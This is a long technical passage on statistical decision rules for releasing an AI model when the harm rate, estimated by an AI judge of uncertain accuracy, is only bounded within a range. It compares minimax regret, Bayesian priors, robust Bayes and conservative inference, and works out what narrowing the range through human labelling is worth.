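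Extra observations can become worthless in the same sense. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) studies a choice between two treatments when part of the population never appears in the sample. If anyone is missing, the largest regret stops falling at some finite sample size. For yes-or-no outcomes with a tenth of the population missing, Stoye's formula puts that point at about 130 observations. With half or more missing, the sample size makes no difference. In the release example, from about 1,800 conversations onward, more data would still improve decisions at many harm rates but not at the worst one, so the largest average regret stays at 139.

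### When optimal rules disagree

Since many rules share the smallest possible largest regret, a company can follow the criterion exactly and still not know what to do. Montiel Olea and colleagues deal with this by looking for the optimal rule that calls for partial adoption least often. Let x be the estimated benefit, which in the release decision is the distance of the estimated midpoint below T. The company withholds the model entirely if x is below −ρ, releases it to everyone if x is above ρ, and in between releases it to a share

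(x + ρ) / 2ρ

of users. The number ρ solves ρ = k × (1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)) and lies between 0 and k. It is close to zero when k is only just above 1.25 standard errors, so the rule is then nearly a simple cutoff. When the range is much wider than the sampling error, ρ is almost equal to k, and the share becomes Manski's fraction. Partial release then happens only if the estimated range includes rates on both sides of T.

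The rule that Stoye and Yata derived instead gives a share of Φ(x / √(2k²/π − σ²)), which never quite reaches 0% or 100%. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, use a different criterion, the average of squared regret, which penalizes procedures whose regret varies a lot from sample to sample. Under it, partial adoption is always optimal, even with no range at all, and the share moves toward one half as the range widens. Applied to the running example with a million conversations and three different thresholds, the rules give these shares:

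| Threshold T | Least partial release (Montiel Olea and colleagues) | Smooth rule (Stoye, Yata) | Squared regret (Kitagawa and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 600 | 88% | 83% | 82% |
| 700 | 100% | 92% | 90% |

The choice of rule makes no practical difference at a threshold of 450, but it does at 700. Under the smooth rule, the company would withhold the model from 8% of its users even though every harm rate in the range is below 700, and it would be hard to justify that to those users.

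Montiel Olea and colleagues give another argument for their own rule. In their illustration, they fixed the true effect in the most similar country at various values and compared the two rules' maximum regret at each. Their rule had the smaller maximum regret at almost every value. Statisticians usually discard a rule if another is at least as good in every possible state and better in some. Montiel Olea and colleagues also prove that this test eliminates no rules if the range includes both gains and losses for some of the possible data. A company therefore needs another reason to choose a rule, and a sensible one is to avoid partial release when the whole range is on one side of T.

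### An extra option can change the choice

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because adding an option that isn't chosen can reverse the choice between the others. Savage compared this to a customer who is about to buy a chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and asks for a duck.

This can happen in a release decision. Suppose the company suspects that its current model has the same faults as the new one, and considers withdrawing the current model as well as withholding the new one. Compared with only withholding the new model, doing both gains 150 units if the harm rate is 668 and loses 50 if it is 112.

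| Option | Regret at 112 | Regret at 668 | Largest regret | Largest regret without the third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the new model | 0 | 368 | 368 | 218 |
| Withhold the new model | 338 | 150 | 338 | 338 |
| Withhold it and withdraw the current one | 388 | 0 | 388 | none |

When the company has two options and can't split users between them, it releases the new model. If a third option is added, it keeps the current model instead, although it has learned nothing new about either model. If the company can split users among the options, adding the third still lowers the new model's share from 61% to 51%, and the other 49% of users get no model.

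Savage agreed that this would be absurd in a rule meant to find the best option, but replied that minimax regret was only a rule of thumb for cases where people cannot say what is best. A rule that ranks options consistently, and also prefers any option that is better whichever way an event turns out, comes close to assigning probabilities, which users of minimax regret are trying to avoid. Savage also thought the behavior less strange in a group, since a committee about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose was also available.

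This is a fair defense of the rule as a rough guide, but the rule still leaves a company open to manipulation. A team that wants a model withheld could add an option that looks very good at the top of the range, knowing that nobody will choose it. The company could make this harder by agreeing on the list of options before anyone calculates the range.

### The ends of the range decide everything

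The formulas use only L, U and T, so the decision can depend on combinations of accuracies that nobody thinks likely. If the company in the running example had allowed a sensitivity as low as 0.50 instead of 0.60, the top of the range would be 802 and the midpoint would be 457, which is above T. The company would then withhold the model if it could not split its users. Partial release is affected less, because the same change only lowers the fraction of users given the model from 61% to 49%.

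Opocher reports that critics often make this complaint, because the states that determine the largest regret can be implausible in practice. As one remedy, Opocher suggests recomputing the worst case after some data have come in, using only the states that remain possible. The range from 112 to 668 already reflects this step for the flag rate. This remedy doesn't help a company that thinks all the accuracies are possible but some are much more likely.

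In an extreme example from Savage, someone in the 1950s is offered an even bet that American cars will have abandoned the internal combustion engine by 1970. A person following minimax regret would toss a coin to decide, even though almost anyone at the time would have been confident that the cars would keep it. Savage found the rule acceptable mainly when its largest regret is small compared with what the alternatives risk and the states that make those alternatives risky are not extremely unlikely. The running example meets the first condition only in part, since the rule's largest regret, 132, is well below the alternatives' 218 and 338 but not small compared with them.

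### Treating equal users unequally

Manski has found that people accept diversification for investments but object to it for medical treatment because it gives similar people different treatments. The reply is that random assignment gives everyone the same chance, even though the results differ. Whether this is enough depends on whether people care about equal chances or equal results, which a regret calculation can't determine.

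The objection is weaker for a chatbot than for a cancer drug, since most users who go without the new model can use an older one. It is stronger if the company gives the model to its best customers first, because users then don't have equal chances of getting it. A fair draw also does nothing for people outside the user base, such as a fraud victim who never had access to the model.

### When harm does not shrink with access

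The fraction (T − L) / (U − L) is correct only if giving the model to 61% of users causes 61% of the harm. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that their result can be read as a share of a population only if one person's treatment does not affect other people. Misuse can break this condition, because a single user can harm many others.

Publishing the model's weights breaks it completely, since anyone who receives a copy can share that copy. Access through the company's own servers can fail in a similar way if the main danger is one catastrophic misuse. If five people want to misuse the model and each has an independent 61% chance of getting access, the chance that at least one gets access is about 99%.

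In the extreme case, any release causes the full harm, while the benefits still depend on how many people have the model. The loss from releasing to a fraction f of users is then h − f × T. At the highest harm rate in the range, releasing to 61% of users loses 394 units, compared with 218 for a full release. Partial release is worse than full release at every harm rate because it gives up benefits without preventing any harm, so the company is left to choose between full release and no release.

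With only those two options, minimax regret again means comparing the midpoint with T, and it gives no extra weight to irreversible harms. A company that wants to weight them more heavily has to do so in the losses or use a more cautious rule.

### Learning from a partial release

A partial release also produces evidence. In what Manski calls adaptive diversification, a planner treats a new group of people in each period, gives each treatment to a randomly chosen share of them, and recalculates the shares after seeing the results. Because the assignment is random, every period is also an experiment. Under Manski's adaptive minimax-regret criterion, the planner applies the ordinary formula in each period, using whatever is known by then. The planner doesn't give anyone a worse allocation in order to learn something that would help people treated later.

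Manski suggests the method for central health systems, such as Britain's National Health Service, and has proposed it with a co-author for tuberculosis care. A developer that runs its own model has similar control over who gets what. Starting from the running example, it could give the model to 61% of users and have people check some of the conversations. Several things might follow:

| What the company learns | New range | New release share |
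|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity is at least 0.70 | 112 to 572 | 73% |
| Sensitivity is at least 0.70 and specificity at most 0.998 | 112 to 430 | 100% |
| Specificity is at least 0.998 | 334 to 668 | 35% |

In the last row, the company has to take the model away from people who already have it, and should plan for that before starting.

Staged release resembles Manski's method. Developers give a model to a small group first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Both approaches limit early harm and let the decision change as evidence comes in. Manski's method assumes that each new group responds in the same way as the last, but early users of a model are often volunteers or trusted partners, who may misuse it less than the public does. Their harm rate would then be a poor guide to the next group's. Random assignment would fix this at the start, but it would not help if attackers arrived later.

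The evidence must also be of a new kind, because running the same judge over the first stage's conversations would not narrow the range. Human review, user complaints and reports of actual incidents can narrow it because they provide information about what the judge misses or wrongly flags.

Staged releases also usually start with far fewer than 61% of users. Suppose a month of partial release would settle the question, and the company would then make the right choice for the other eleven months. Averaged over the year, the largest regret is about 27 units if the first month covers 5% of users and about 11 if it covers 61%. By this measure, a small first stage is too cautious. A company should still start small if it suspects that its range is wrong and the true harm rate could be far above 668, or if a few early misuses could do irreversible damage. The minimax regret formula can't determine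 how small the first stage should be in those cases.

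## Theory of Bayesian expected loss: averaging over the range with a prior

Minimax regret uses only the two ends of the range, so it ignores a company's judgment that some harm rates in between are much more likely than others. Bayesian expected loss weights the loss at each harm rate by how likely the company thinks that rate is. The company's initial probabilities are called the prior. After seeing the data, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior.

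In the running example, releasing the model at a harm rate h loses h − T, and withholding it loses nothing. The average of h − T is the average of h minus T, so

expected loss from releasing = mean harm rate − T

and the company releases the model if the mean is below T. How far the harm rate might be from the mean makes no difference. A company that is certain the rate is 390 and a company that thinks every rate from 112 to 668 equally likely have the same mean. With T at 450, both expect to gain 60 units per 100,000 conversations and both release the model, although the second has more reason to investigate first.

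Releasing the model to a fraction f of users has an expected loss of f × (mean − T), which is lowest when f is either 0% or 100%. Manski points out that a Bayesian planner with linear welfare divides people between two treatments only if the treatments have equal expected values, in which case every division is equally good. At a threshold of 450, a Bayesian company therefore releases the model to everyone, whereas a company using minimax regret releases it to 61% of users.

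### When uncertainty itself counts against release

Harm can grow faster than the harm rate. A response team may cope with 200 incidents a week and fall apart at 400. Suppose the loss from harm is h² / T instead of h, so that doubling the rate quadruples the loss. Releasing then loses h² / T − T, which is still zero at the break-even rate. Because the average of h² is the square of the mean plus the variance, the condition for release becomes

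mean² + variance < T²

If every rate in the range is equally likely, the standard deviation is about 161 and the square root of the left-hand side is about 421. If T is 410, a company that knows the rate is 390 would release the model, but a company that knows only the range, with a mean of 390, would withhold it. If T is 450, both would release it.

Partial release can also be the best option, as Manski notes for a planner whose welfare function is concave. If the loss from harm depends on the square of the total harm, f × h, the best share of users is T² divided by twice the average of h². With T at 450, that share is 67% if the harm rate is known to be 390 and 57% if it could be anywhere in the range. Most of the gap between 57% and 100% arises because the loss grows faster than the number of users, which would be true even if the company knew the harm rate exactly.

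### Why more data never outweigh the prior

In this problem, two analysts who start with different priors don't move closer together as data accumulate, as they would in most statistical problems. Harm rates of 112 and 668, each with its own pair of accuracies, both predict the 500 flags. If an analyst considers one rate twice as likely as the other, she will still consider it twice as likely after another million conversations with the same flag rate.

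Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, described this as the lack of a "Bayesian free lunch". An analyst with a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1, can always carry out the calculation, but for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves the corresponding result for large samples, in which the data determine the region of possible values and the prior determines the probabilities inside it.

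An analyst can remove the remaining uncertainty by assumption. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) says that determining such a quantity exactly in a parametric model requires a prior that puts all its weight on a single value, which it calls artificial. A company does this when it assumes a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.9975 and reports a harm rate of 334.

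The prior also affects how to read a Bayesian interval. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derived a large-sample approximation to the posterior and used it to compare Bayesian credible sets with confidence sets. In the running example, if every rate from 112 to 668 is equally likely, the central 90% credible interval runs from about 140 to 640. This interval lies inside the range, while Imbens and Manski's confidence interval extends slightly beyond it. If the true harm rate is 650, the credible interval misses it, and a larger sample makes that miss more certain.

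Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, studied this for the same problem that the judge creates, estimating the prevalence of a trait when sensitivity and specificity are uncertain. The priors were flat for sensitivity above 0.70 and specificity above 0.90, and a quarter of the population tested positive. Gustafson simulated data under five pairs of true sensitivity and specificity. As the sample grew, the 90% interval's chance of containing the true prevalence approached 100% for the three pairs farthest from the corner of the prior, and zero for the two closest to it, such as a sensitivity of 0.71 with a specificity of 0.99.

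The intervals are still right 90% of the time on average if the true accuracies vary from study to study as the prior assumes. But if a developer uses one judge for every release, and that judge's accuracies are near the corner, the interval could be wrong for model after model.

### Flat priors that lead to opposite decisions

A company with no strong views might choose a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, but it has to decide which quantity the prior is flat for. If it spreads probability evenly over harm rates from 112 to 668, the mean is the midpoint, about 390. It could instead treat all sensitivities from 0.60 to 0.90 and all specificities from 0.996 to 0.999 as equally likely, and as independent of each other and of the flag rate. Averaging the Rogan-Gladen estimate over all the combinations then gives about 339.

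The second figure is lower because few combinations of sensitivity and specificity produce a very high harm rate. A rate above 600 requires a specificity above about 0.9986 and a sensitivity below about 0.67. The chance of a rate above 600 is 1.5% under the flat priors on accuracy and 12% under the flat distribution over the range. For a rate above 450, the chances are 21% and 39%.

With T at 450, the company releases the model under either choice of prior. With T at 360, it withholds the model under the flat distribution over harm rates, which gives an expected loss of 30 units, but releases it under the flat priors on accuracy, which give an expected gain of 21. Both calculations use the same flags, bounds on accuracy and loss function.

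Other priors that sound neutral give different means. Gustafson's version uses a flat prior on the harm rate from 0 to 100% before anyone sees the flags, and flat priors on sensitivity and specificity. In the running example, this gives a mean of about 343. This is slightly higher than 339 because a less accurate judge produces nearly the same flag rate over a wider span of harm rates, so low accuracies gain a little weight after the flags are counted. A company might also think that a rate between 10 and 100 per 100,000 is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000, which makes the prior flat on a logarithmic scale. With flat priors on accuracy, that gives a mean of about 293.

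| Flat prior on | Mean harm rate | Expected loss if T is 360 | Decision at 360 | Decision at 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rates within the range | 390 | +30 | withhold | release |
| Both accuracies | 339 | −21 | release | release |
| Both accuracies and the harm rate before the flags | 343 | −17 | release | release |
| Both accuracies and the logarithm of the harm rate | 293 | −67 | release | release |

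None of these priors represents complete ignorance, since a prior that is flat for one quantity is usually uneven for another. A company can check a prior on the judge's accuracy against human labels, but it has no similar check for a flat distribution over 112 to 668, because nobody would have chosen those endpoints before seeing the flag rate. The flat distribution is convenient, but it is the hardest of the four to defend as anyone's opinion.

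Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, tested whether the shape of the posterior inside the range is useful. Each distribution's score was its density at the true value, averaged over many simulated cases. In a model of patients who don't follow their assigned treatment, the posterior density at the true value was typically about 12% higher than that of a flat distribution over the same range. In a genetics example, it was about 21% higher.

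These gains assume that the prior is correct. Gustafson also simulated cases in which the true values came from a distribution other than the prior, and the posterior kept its advantage. But these cases changed only the proportions of patients who do and don't follow their assignment, which a large sample reveals. The prior on the outcomes that the data never reveal stayed correct, so with unlimited data the posterior could not have done worse than the flat distribution. The corresponding risk in the release decision is a wrong prior on the judge's accuracy, and the simulations did not test that kind of error.

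### The prior that matches minimax regret

A company can also ask which prior would make its decision hardest. Suppose it puts probability p on the top of the range and the rest on the bottom. It is indifferent between releasing and withholding the model when the mean equals T:

p × U + (1 − p) × L = T

p = (T − L) / (U − L)

In the running example, p is 338 / 556, or about 61%, which is also the share of users who get the model under minimax regret. The two match because they solve the same equation. That share makes the regret equal at both ends of the range, and this prior makes the expected regret equal for releasing and withholding. Releasing has a regret of 218 with probability 61%, and withholding has a regret of 338 with probability 39%, so each has an expected regret of about 132.

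Statisticians call this the least favorable prior. With any other probabilities on the two ends, one of the options would have an expected regret below 132, and a Bayesian company would choose it. In the game against Nature, 61% is both Nature's best probability for the top of the range and the company's best share of users to release to. A company that believed this prior would expect the same regret from any share, so the prior alone does not lead to partial release. The reason to release to 61% of users is that the expected regret stays at 132 even if Nature changes the probabilities.

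Minimax regret is pessimistic compared with an ordinary prior. Its least favorable prior gives a 61% chance to the very top of the range, while the flat priors on accuracy give a 1.5% chance to everything above 600. Nobody has to believe the least favorable prior, which is only a by-product of the mathematics. But a company that uses minimax regret when its experts think such high rates unlikely is still giving up expected benefits to protect against them.

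In *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) work out which case is hardest when the data are also noisy. In their simplest example, the hardest case is a range centered on the break-even point, which in the running example would mean a T of about 390. They then let the range shrink at the same rate as the sampling error, so that both still matter in large samples, and recover Stoye's cutoff of 1.25 standard errors. When a dataset is so large that sampling error hardly matters, as with the company's million judged conversations, they recommend estimating the range and using the minimax-regret formula as if the estimate were exact.

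### Using a set of priors

A company that finds a single prior too precise can use several. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the best-known rule for doing so in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). The decision-maker calculates the expected loss of each option under every prior in a set, then picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. This is the same as minimizing ordinary Bayesian expected loss if the set contains only one prior, and the same as the worst-case rule if it contains every distribution over the range.

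One way to build a set is to start from a preferred prior and allow for some chance that it is wrong. Suppose the company starts with the flat priors on accuracy, with their mean of 339, but gives a weight ε to the possibility that some other distribution over the range is right. The worst such distribution puts everything at 668, so the company releases the model if

(1 − ε) × 339 + ε × 668 < 450

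which holds if ε is below about 34%. A board may find it easier to discuss whether its doubts about the prior are above or below a third than to agree on the prior itself.

If the company applies the same set to regret instead of loss, it still releases the model to everyone when ε is below 34%. Above 34%, it releases the model to 61% of users, whereas under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule it would withhold the model from everyone. Under either rule, the company has to choose ε without any guidance from the flags.

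Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa avoid that choice with robust Bayesian inference. The analyst uses a single prior for what the data can reveal, here the flag rate, and allows every possible distribution for the rest. Once the flag rate is known, the posterior means under these priors run from 112 to 668. The company has made no arbitrary assumptions about where the harm rate lies in the range, but it still knows only the range and needs a decision rule.

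*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) shows another drawback of using many priors. A decision-maker can apply them before seeing the data, to plan an action for every possible result, or afterwards, to choose an action for the observed result. The two approaches lead to the same decision with a single prior but often to different decisions with a set of priors, because the worst prior for the whole plan can differ from the worst prior for the observed result.

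To get exact answers, they assume that the center of the range can take only two values, equally likely and equally far above and below the break-even point T. In the running example, these are 60 below T and 60 above it. A company that minimizes its largest expected regret after seeing the flags then releases to 61% of users if the estimate is favorable and to 39% if it is not, however large the sample. A company that chose its rule before a test of 1,000 conversations would release to everyone after a favorable estimate and to nobody after an unfavorable one. This result uses a normal approximation, which is crude with about five flags. With a million conversations, the two approaches nearly agree.

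The disagreement matters for a developer that publishes its release plan in advance, because once the results arrive it may have a reason to depart from the plan, even with the same priors and attitude to risk. Under the after-data rule, even overwhelmingly good results never raise the share above 61%. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues point out that the rule's regret therefore doesn't fade as the evidence becomes more favorable. This defect comes from allowing the center only two values, which they did to keep the mathematics simple.

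### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as nuclear reactor shutdown systems, have their own version of these methods, called conservative Bayesian inference. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed it. An assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports well. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Many priors are consistent with such a belief, and the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic answer to the question being asked.

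Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much extra testing this caution requires. They considered software that responds to separate demands and has an unknown probability of failing on each. Under a flat prior on that probability, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior assigns to three bands of failure probability (very low, low and higher). Under the worst prior that fits those three probabilities, the software needs between about 39,000 and 47,000 successful demands, depending on where the low band ends. If the software fails once during testing, the total needed is 9,229 demands under the flat prior and between about 52,000 and 63,000 under the worst one.

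Caution can also make approval impossible. If the assessor divides the failure probabilities into only two bands and the software fails even once, the guaranteed probability of future success is zero, however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, arguing that the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to rule out very unreliable software. They acknowledge that their model treats demands as independent, and that earlier work found small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

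The method is simpler to apply to the release decision, because the flags don't change the probabilities inside the range. Suppose the company can defend only a 90% probability that the harm rate is below 400. The worst distribution consistent with that puts 90% probability on 400 and 10% on 668, with a mean of about 427, so the company releases the model. If it can defend 90% only for a rate below 450, the worst mean is about 472 and it withholds the model. Even at 99%, the worst mean would be about 452, which is still too high. Being nearly sure that the harm rate is below T is therefore never enough under this method, and the company needs confidence in a somewhat lower limit.

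Unlike people deciding whether to release an AI model, software assessors can usually see whether the software failed. More testing therefore eventually outweighs a cautious prior, if the prior is detailed enough.

### Whether a single prior can be credible

The main theoretical argument for using one prior is coherence. Savage proved that a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if minimizing expected loss under a single probability distribution. Such a person never reverses a choice when an irrelevant option is added, as a user of minimax regret can. They also never have a reason to abandon a plan made under the same prior when the expected results arrive.

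A prior also lets the company use what its staff know. For example, reviewers may have noticed that the judge often flags violent fiction, which makes low specificity more likely and lowers the mean harm rate. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) treats a prior on the uncertain quantity as a way to include researchers' beliefs. It also lets analysts draw conclusions about the range alone if they find such a prior too hard to specify or contrary to the spirit of partial identification.

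Manski objects that decision-makers often have no credible basis for a prior. Under his Law of Decreasing Credibility, conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them become stronger, and a prior over the whole range is a much stronger assumption than the range alone. Coherence does not answer this objection, because a company's probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still badly wrong.

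A Bayesian can reply that the range rests on judgment too. The company in the running example rules out a sensitivity of 0.59, yet under minimax regret it declines to say whether 0.75 is more likely than 0.60. It would be odd to know the limits firmly and have no opinion about the values between them. This reply is strongest when the accuracy intervals come from human labels, because the labels usually make values near the middle more likely. It is weaker when the interval mostly reflects doubt about whether an old calibration set applies to a new model, because the company may then have no idea which way the judge's accuracy has moved.

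The choice of prior matters less in some decisions than in others. The four flat priors above have means from 293 to 390, a much narrower span than 112 to 668. At a threshold of 450, the company would release the model under any of them. With a flat prior on sensitivity, it would decide against release only if it believed that the judge's specificity averages more than about 0.9983, compared with 0.9975 in the middle of its interval. People who disagree about the prior can argue about the judge's average specificity, which is easier than arguing about probabilities for the harm rate itself.

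If T lies between 293 and 390, the release decision depends largely on the prior, and Manski's objection is hard to answer. A developer that wants to release its model could choose whichever neutral-sounding prior gives the lowest mean, and judging more conversations would never show that the prior was wrong. Fixing the prior before anyone sees the flag rate would make it harder to choose one for its result. An outside reviewer could also ask the developer to use human labels to justify its prior on the judge's accuracy, and to show how the decision changes under alternative priors.

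## When the range is too wide to decide, and what narrowing it is worth

When a company's decision depends on the choice of prior, the width of its range alone is a poor test of whether the range is useful. With T at 450, every rate in a range from 0 to 440 favors release, but a range from 430 to 470 leaves the question open even though it is much narrower.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* makes the same point about medicine. A doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively only needs to know whether the patient's chance of illness is above the treatment threshold, but researchers judge predictions by their average squared error, which ignores the threshold. If an AI model's true harm rate is 334, and that is low enough to release it, an estimate of 460 is closer than an estimate of 100 but would lead the company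 to withhold the model, while the estimate of 100 would lead to the right decision.

A range's position also matters when analysts combine studies. In the paper's example, three studies give ranges for a survival rate of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. Together they imply a rate of 50% to 60%. The narrowest range, 40% to 70%, contributes nothing because the other two set both limits.

*Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) asked whether Colombia should raise the ability score required for a college subsidy. Data from students near the existing cutoff suggested a net loss of about $6,300 for each student who would lose the subsidy. For a rise of 8 points, the widest range they considered ran from a loss of $9,300 to a loss of $3,400, so the answer was no. For a rise of 38 points, the range under the same assumption ran from a loss of $18,600 to a gain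 of $5,900, and the minimax regret rule was to raise the score with a probability of 24%.

### Why no decision rule can be ruled out

When a range crosses the threshold, the data may not rule out even bad decision rules. A rule is dominated if it is never better and sometimes worse than some other rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no rule is dominated if the range crosses the threshold for every data distribution in some open set. For a single flag rate, this means that the range crosses the threshold for every rate in some interval.

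In the running example, the range crosses 450 whenever the judge's long-run flag rate is between about 0.37% and 0.80%, so the condition holds. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose rule B dominates rule A, and take any flag rate between 0.37% and 0.80%. The true harm rate could be above or below T.
2. If B releases the model more often than A at that flag rate, B does worse when the harm rate is above T. If B releases it less often, B does worse when the harm rate is below T. So both rules must release equally often, on average over samples, at every flag rate in the interval.
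3. With normally distributed data, two rules can match on average across a whole interval only if they make the same decision for practically every sample. B is then the same rule as A and cannot dominate it.

The third step uses a property called bounded completeness. A count of flags, which follows a binomial distribution, also has this property, but some other kinds of noise do not. Montiel Olea and colleagues give an example where the errors cannot exceed a fixed size and a coin flip is dominated.

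The result covers some strange rules, such as releasing models that the judge flags often and withholding models that it flags rarely. This rule isn't dominated under the accuracy intervals in the running example, although a 1956 theorem by Karlin and Rubin shows that it would be if the company knew the judge's accuracy exactly.

But some rules are still more sensible than others. An observed flag rate of 0.10% is too low for any harm rate above zero, so it would be silly to withhold a model after seeing it. A rule that does so is undominated only because a model with a true flag rate of 0.50% could, in principle, produce such a sample, though with a million conversations the observed rate would be about 57 standard errors from the true one. The theorem matters in practice when the observed flag rate is between 0.37% and 0.80%, because rules that disagree there each do better in some states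 that the data can't rule out.

For a developer in that position, the data support release only when combined with a prior or a decision rule such as minimax regret. The developer should therefore not say simply that its data support release, and a reviewer can reasonably ask which prior or rule it used. Showing that the decision procedure is not dominated does not strengthen the case for release, because the opposite procedure is not dominated either.

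A larger sample doesn't help much with the choice of rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues show in later work that if the range stays fixed as the sample grows, the largest regrets of many rules converge to the same limit. Comparing the rules' largest regrets at a fixed flag rate does eliminate some of them, such as always releasing to half of users. At a flag rate of 0.50%, that rule has a largest regret of 169, compared with 132 for releasing to the best share of users. But this is still a worst-case comparison, so someone who rejects such comparisons has no reason to accept it.

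### What is at stake

A more useful measure than width is the regret that remains after the company has limited it as far as possible. Releasing to the minimax-regret share of users leaves a largest regret of

(U − T) × (T − L) / (U − L)

In the running example, the largest regret is 132 units per 100,000 conversations. It falls to zero as T approaches either end of the range. A range from 112 to 460 is almost nine times as wide as one from 430 to 470, but both give a largest regret of about 10.

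The same figure is the most that information about the harm rate can be worth to the company. If the company knew the rate exactly, it would have no regret, so perfect knowledge is worth the expected regret of the best choice without it. That regret is 132 per 100,000 conversations under the least favorable prior and no higher under any other prior on the range. A study that gives only partial knowledge is worth no more.

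Under most priors, perfect knowledge is worth well below the ceiling. With a flat distribution over the range, it is worth about 43. With flat priors on both accuracies, it is worth about 14, because the company releases the model and has only a 21% chance of being wrong, usually by a small amount.

| Prior | Value of perfect knowledge per 100,000 | Value over 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
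| Least favorable | 132 | 13,200 |
| Flat over the range | 43 | 4,300 |
| Flat on both accuracies | 14 | 1,400 |

For a model that will handle 10 million conversations, learning the exact harm rate is worth at most as much as preventing 13,200 harmful ones. Whether the range is too wide depends on whether narrowing it would cost less than that benefit is worth.

### Which measurement would settle the example

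The company could more precisely measure the judge's specificity, its sensitivity, or both. Suppose the new intervals are 0.9975 to 0.9985 for specificity and 0.80 to 0.90 for sensitivity.

| What the company narrows | Range | Width | Largest regret that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 to 668 | 556 | 132 |
| Specificity | 279 to 585 | 306 | 75 |
| Sensitivity | 112 to 501 | 389 | 44 |
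| Both | 279 to 438 | 159 | 0 |

Only the last row settles the decision, because every rate in it is below 450, so every rule releases the model. To get this result, the company has to recalculate the range from both new intervals together. If it just kept the rates common to the two middle ranges, it would get 279 to 501, because the top of each range still assumes the old extreme value of the other accuracy.

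If the company can measure only sensitivity or specificity, the better choice depends on its decision rule. Measuring specificity narrows the harm-rate range more, but measuring sensitivity reduces regret more, because it lowers the top of the range without raising the bottom. A company using minimax regret would therefore prefer to measure sensitivity.

A Bayesian company with flat priors on accuracy would do the opposite. It would release the model whatever the sensitivity, because its mean harm rate would be about 418 even if it learned that sensitivity was 0.60, so learning sensitivity alone is worth nothing to it. Learning specificity exactly is worth about 10 of the 14 units, because the company would withhold the model if specificity were above about 0.9983.

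If sensitivity instead turned out to be between 0.60 and 0.70, the two new intervals together would give a range of 358 to 585. The largest regret would be about 55, and the company would still need a decision rule.

### Finding the labels

By the usual approximation, a 95% confidence interval of 0.9975 to 0.9985 for specificity requires human labels on about 31,000 harmless conversations. An interval of 0.80 to 0.90 for sensitivity requires labels on about 200 harmful conversations.

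The company can avoid collecting the harmless labels by checking a sample of flagged conversations instead. It already knows that the judge flags 500 conversations in every 100,000. If people read a random sample of the flagged conversations and find that 60% are truly harmful, then about 200 of the 500 flags are false alarms and specificity is about 0.998. Reading about 90 flagged conversations is enough to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points, which gives the same interval for specificity as the 31,000 harmless labels. The flagged conversations also come from the new model, so the company doesn't have to assume that an old calibration still applies.

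Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on harmful conversations that the judge missed. A company would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to find 200 harmful ones if the harm rate is 668 per 100,000, and about 180,000 if it is 112. It could instead write harmful conversations or collect them from people paid to attack the model, but these may be easier for the judge to detect than real ones. Medical researchers face the same problem. According to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, they usually measure a test's accuracy on special groups of patients whose illness they can confirm, then assume it is equally accurate for everyone else.

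Grouping conversations by the judge's confidence can make better use of scarce human labels. Shen and colleagues estimated failure rates separately within such groups and reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative they tested. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. For a rare harm, reviewers could concentrate on conversations the judge nearly flagged, provided they also sample the rest and weight each group by its share of traffic.

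For a single release, it may be better not to calibrate the judge. If people read 31,000 random conversations from the new model and the harm rate is 334 per 100,000, their count gives a 95% confidence interval of about 334 ± 64, which is wholly below T. Calibration makes more sense when the company will reuse the judge on many models, but the company then has to assume that the judge's accuracy carries over. Direct counting also becomes expensive for rarer harms. If the harm rate and T were both a hundred times lower, the same relative precision would take about 3 million conversations. Reviewers also make mistakes, and a reviewer who wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful adds about 100 per 100,000 to the estimated rate.

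Suppose the model will handle 10 million conversations, and the company reads 60,000 random conversations at $3 each, for a total of $180,000. At a harm rate of 334 per 100,000, it would find about 200 harmful ones. Even under the least favorable prior, the $180,000 is worth paying only if preventing a harmful conversation is worth at least $14. With flat priors on accuracy, preventing one must be worth at least $130.

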